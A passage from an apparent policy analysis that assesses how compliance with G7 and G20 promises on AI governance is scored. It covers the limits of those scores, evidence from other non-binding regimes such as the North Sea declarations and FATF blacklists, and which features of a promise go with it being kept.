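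Promises to talk are also very easy to keep. In Raina and Batra (2024), *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, all 20 members, from the United States to Russia, got full marks for the New Delhi promise of "further discussions", giving it a score of 100 per cent. To earn +1, a government had to promote both cooperation and discussions on governing AI, and a supportive statement could count towards cooperation. The government did not have to change anything about its own AI systems. The G7's Apulia promise on inclusion at work scored 94 per cent under a much stricter standard in Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*. Full marks required at least four "strong actions", such as training programmes for marginalised communities, and attending a meeting counted only as a weak one. France fell short and got 0.

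Even the stricter test measures governments' actions, not their results. The Apulia promise was about fairness at work, but a government could get full marks for four programmes that had no effect on who got jobs.

Governments may also have planned the action anyway. The coding manual does not require "strict causality" between the promise and the action, although analysts give more weight to actions with a clear link to the summit. Among Argentina's actions on the New Delhi promise, Raina and Batra list a seminar on web accessibility and AI that the country helped to organise on 20 September 2023, ten days after the summit. It was the third in a series, so the organisers had almost certainly planned it before the leaders met. Raina and Batra also list a UN resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. More than 170 states outside the G20 accepted that resolution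 without having made the promise.

Scores can also rise because researchers find more evidence. In their *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), Raina and Batra gave Argentina and Mexico half marks, for an average of 95 per cent. The final report adds that Argentina joined a group supporting the Hiroshima process on 2 May 2024 and helped to adopt the Council of Europe convention on 17 May. Both events happened before the interim report's cut-off date of 19 May, so at least part of the rise in Argentina's score came from better research.

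The manual allows credit for action taken before the summit. A government that has already done everything a promise requires gets full credit if it does not reverse course. This is a reasonable way to measure whether governments conform to the text, but it does not show whether the text influenced them.

The rules are strict when evidence is missing. Analysts who search thoroughly and find no evidence about a member must give it −1, which can penalise a government that acts without publicity. Still, scores bunch near the top. At the 2023 Hiroshima summit, the lowest-scoring promise in the sample got 75 per cent, according to the G7 Research Group. When nearly every promise scores highly, we can't learn much from the scores about what makes a promise succeed.

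In March 2026 Kirton tried to correct for easy promises. He sorted the 20 promises from Kananaskis by their verbs, counting a promise as ambitious if it committed members to doing more than before. In the interim results, the 12 ambitious promises averaged 78 per cent and the eight unambitious ones were listed at 35 per cent. He concluded that members had kept the harder promises better. Most of the gap between the two averages exists because the method halves the scores of unambitious promises, which originally averaged about 70 per cent.

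A small gap remains, and Kirton found a larger one, 78 against 60 per cent, in a sample from the 1996 summit in Lyon. But the verb is a poor guide to how hard a promise is to keep. The Kananaskis promise to promote investment in quantum technology counts as ambitious because it uses "promote", yet every member was scored as fully complying. Japan and the United States only partially complied with the promise on smaller firms, which counts as unambitious because it uses "sustain".

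Stricter tests produce lower figures. *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, measured how far G7 governments had achieved the economic results they promised, such as lower inflation. It found that governments had delivered only about a third of what they promised. The Toronto group, which adapted the economists' method, reports 78 per cent. Some of the difference reflects bad luck, because no government fully controls inflation.

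Research on AI companies has found a similar gap. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies against a detailed list of criteria. The average score was just over 50 per cent. For protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, it was only 17 per cent. These promises came from companies rather than governments, but they were closer to AI safety than anything the Toronto groups have scored.

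### Whether non-binding promises change conduct

To learn what governments would have done without a promise, researchers need a comparison, and the best ones come from other fields.

In 1987 ministers from the countries around the North Sea issued a non-binding declaration that they would cut the nutrients and hazardous substances reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. Binding conventions had covered the same pollution since the 1970s, but progress had been slow. Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad compared the two approaches in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), and found that the declarations led to more ambitious goals and faster action. Most countries roughly met the target for phosphorus, which treatment plants can remove from sewage. Most missed the nitrogen target, which would have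 required changes in how farmers worked.

The Financial Action Task Force's non-binding rules on money laundering provide stronger evidence. The task force reviews countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Banks and investors treat a listed country as risky, so its government loses money until it acts. In the earlier example's terms, reviewers raise p, the chance that others notice a breach, and markets raise R, the loss that follows.

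When each government gains by breaking a shared promise, many may break it, as happened with trade. In November 2008 the G20 leaders said they would not raise new trade barriers for 12 months. *Trade Protection* (2009), by the World Bank economists Elisa Gamberoni and Richard Newfarmer, reported that 17 of the 20 members had adopted measures that restricted trade by March 2009. Defenders of the promise point out that nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed. The promise may have helped prevent one, but World Trade Organization rules also bound the members, and many of their companies depended on imported parts.

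No comparable study of AI summit statements seems to exist yet. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly count words and promises. Kirton found that 21 of the G7's 24 promises on AI in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the 2025 AI statement. This supports the impression that leaders have turned from risk to adoption, though his category of risk is broad enough to include privacy and intellectual property. The count covers only what leaders wrote, and their governments could be doing either more or less about risk at home while promises about it fall.

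Such a study would need a comparison group of governments that did not make the promise. The AI summits could provide one, because some countries endorsed each text and others did not. But governments choose whether to sign, and those that care about AI safety would probably do more about it whether or not they signed.

### What goes with a promise being kept

The Toronto researchers look for what they call compliance catalysts, such as a deadline, a named organisation or an instruction to ministers. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* cautiously describes these as elements "thought by summit analysts and practitioners to raise or lower compliance".

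Two researchers in the G7 group examined deadlines in the preview volume for the Evian summit, with mixed results. Dobson found that development promises with a one-year timetable averaged 90 per cent compliance. Pirzada found that climate promises with a deadline averaged 76 per cent, slightly below the G7's overall average. Climate promises that mentioned the UN's climate convention did little better, at 79 per cent. These are simple averages, so they do not allow for differences in how hard the promises were to keep.

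The AI texts suggest that deadlines are most likely to be met when someone with staff has to produce a specific thing. The G7's work plan on AI and energy, Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and the first UN Dialogue all came on time. Companies were less reliable with their safety frameworks, and the Seoul ministers, who had no staff of their own for the task, produced no thresholds.

A change of government may matter as much as the wording. The United States scored 73 per cent on the promises from Kananaskis, which Donald Trump had accepted. It scored 27 per cent, the lowest of any G20 member, on the promises from Rio, which Joe Biden had accepted two months before leaving office. The two summits covered different subjects, so the gap is not all due to the change of president.

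Rapson and Kirton (2024) want to use past scores to predict which new promises are at risk of being broken, and have put simulators for the G7 and the G20 online. These could help a host spot such a promise while sherpas can still change it. But a model trained on these scores will favour whatever scores high, and bare promises of further discussions score very high, so a host who followed its predictions too closely would write easier promises.

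The evidence on deadlines and mandates has a similar weakness. Governments are more willing to accept a date, a named body or a review when they already intend to act. For example, adding a deadline to the APEC leaders' sentence on misuse would make failure easier to see, but it might not make the governments act. Morse's findings on money laundering are more convincing because they come from comparing countries under the same rules, but the countries on the list still differed from the others in ways that a researcher can only partly account for.
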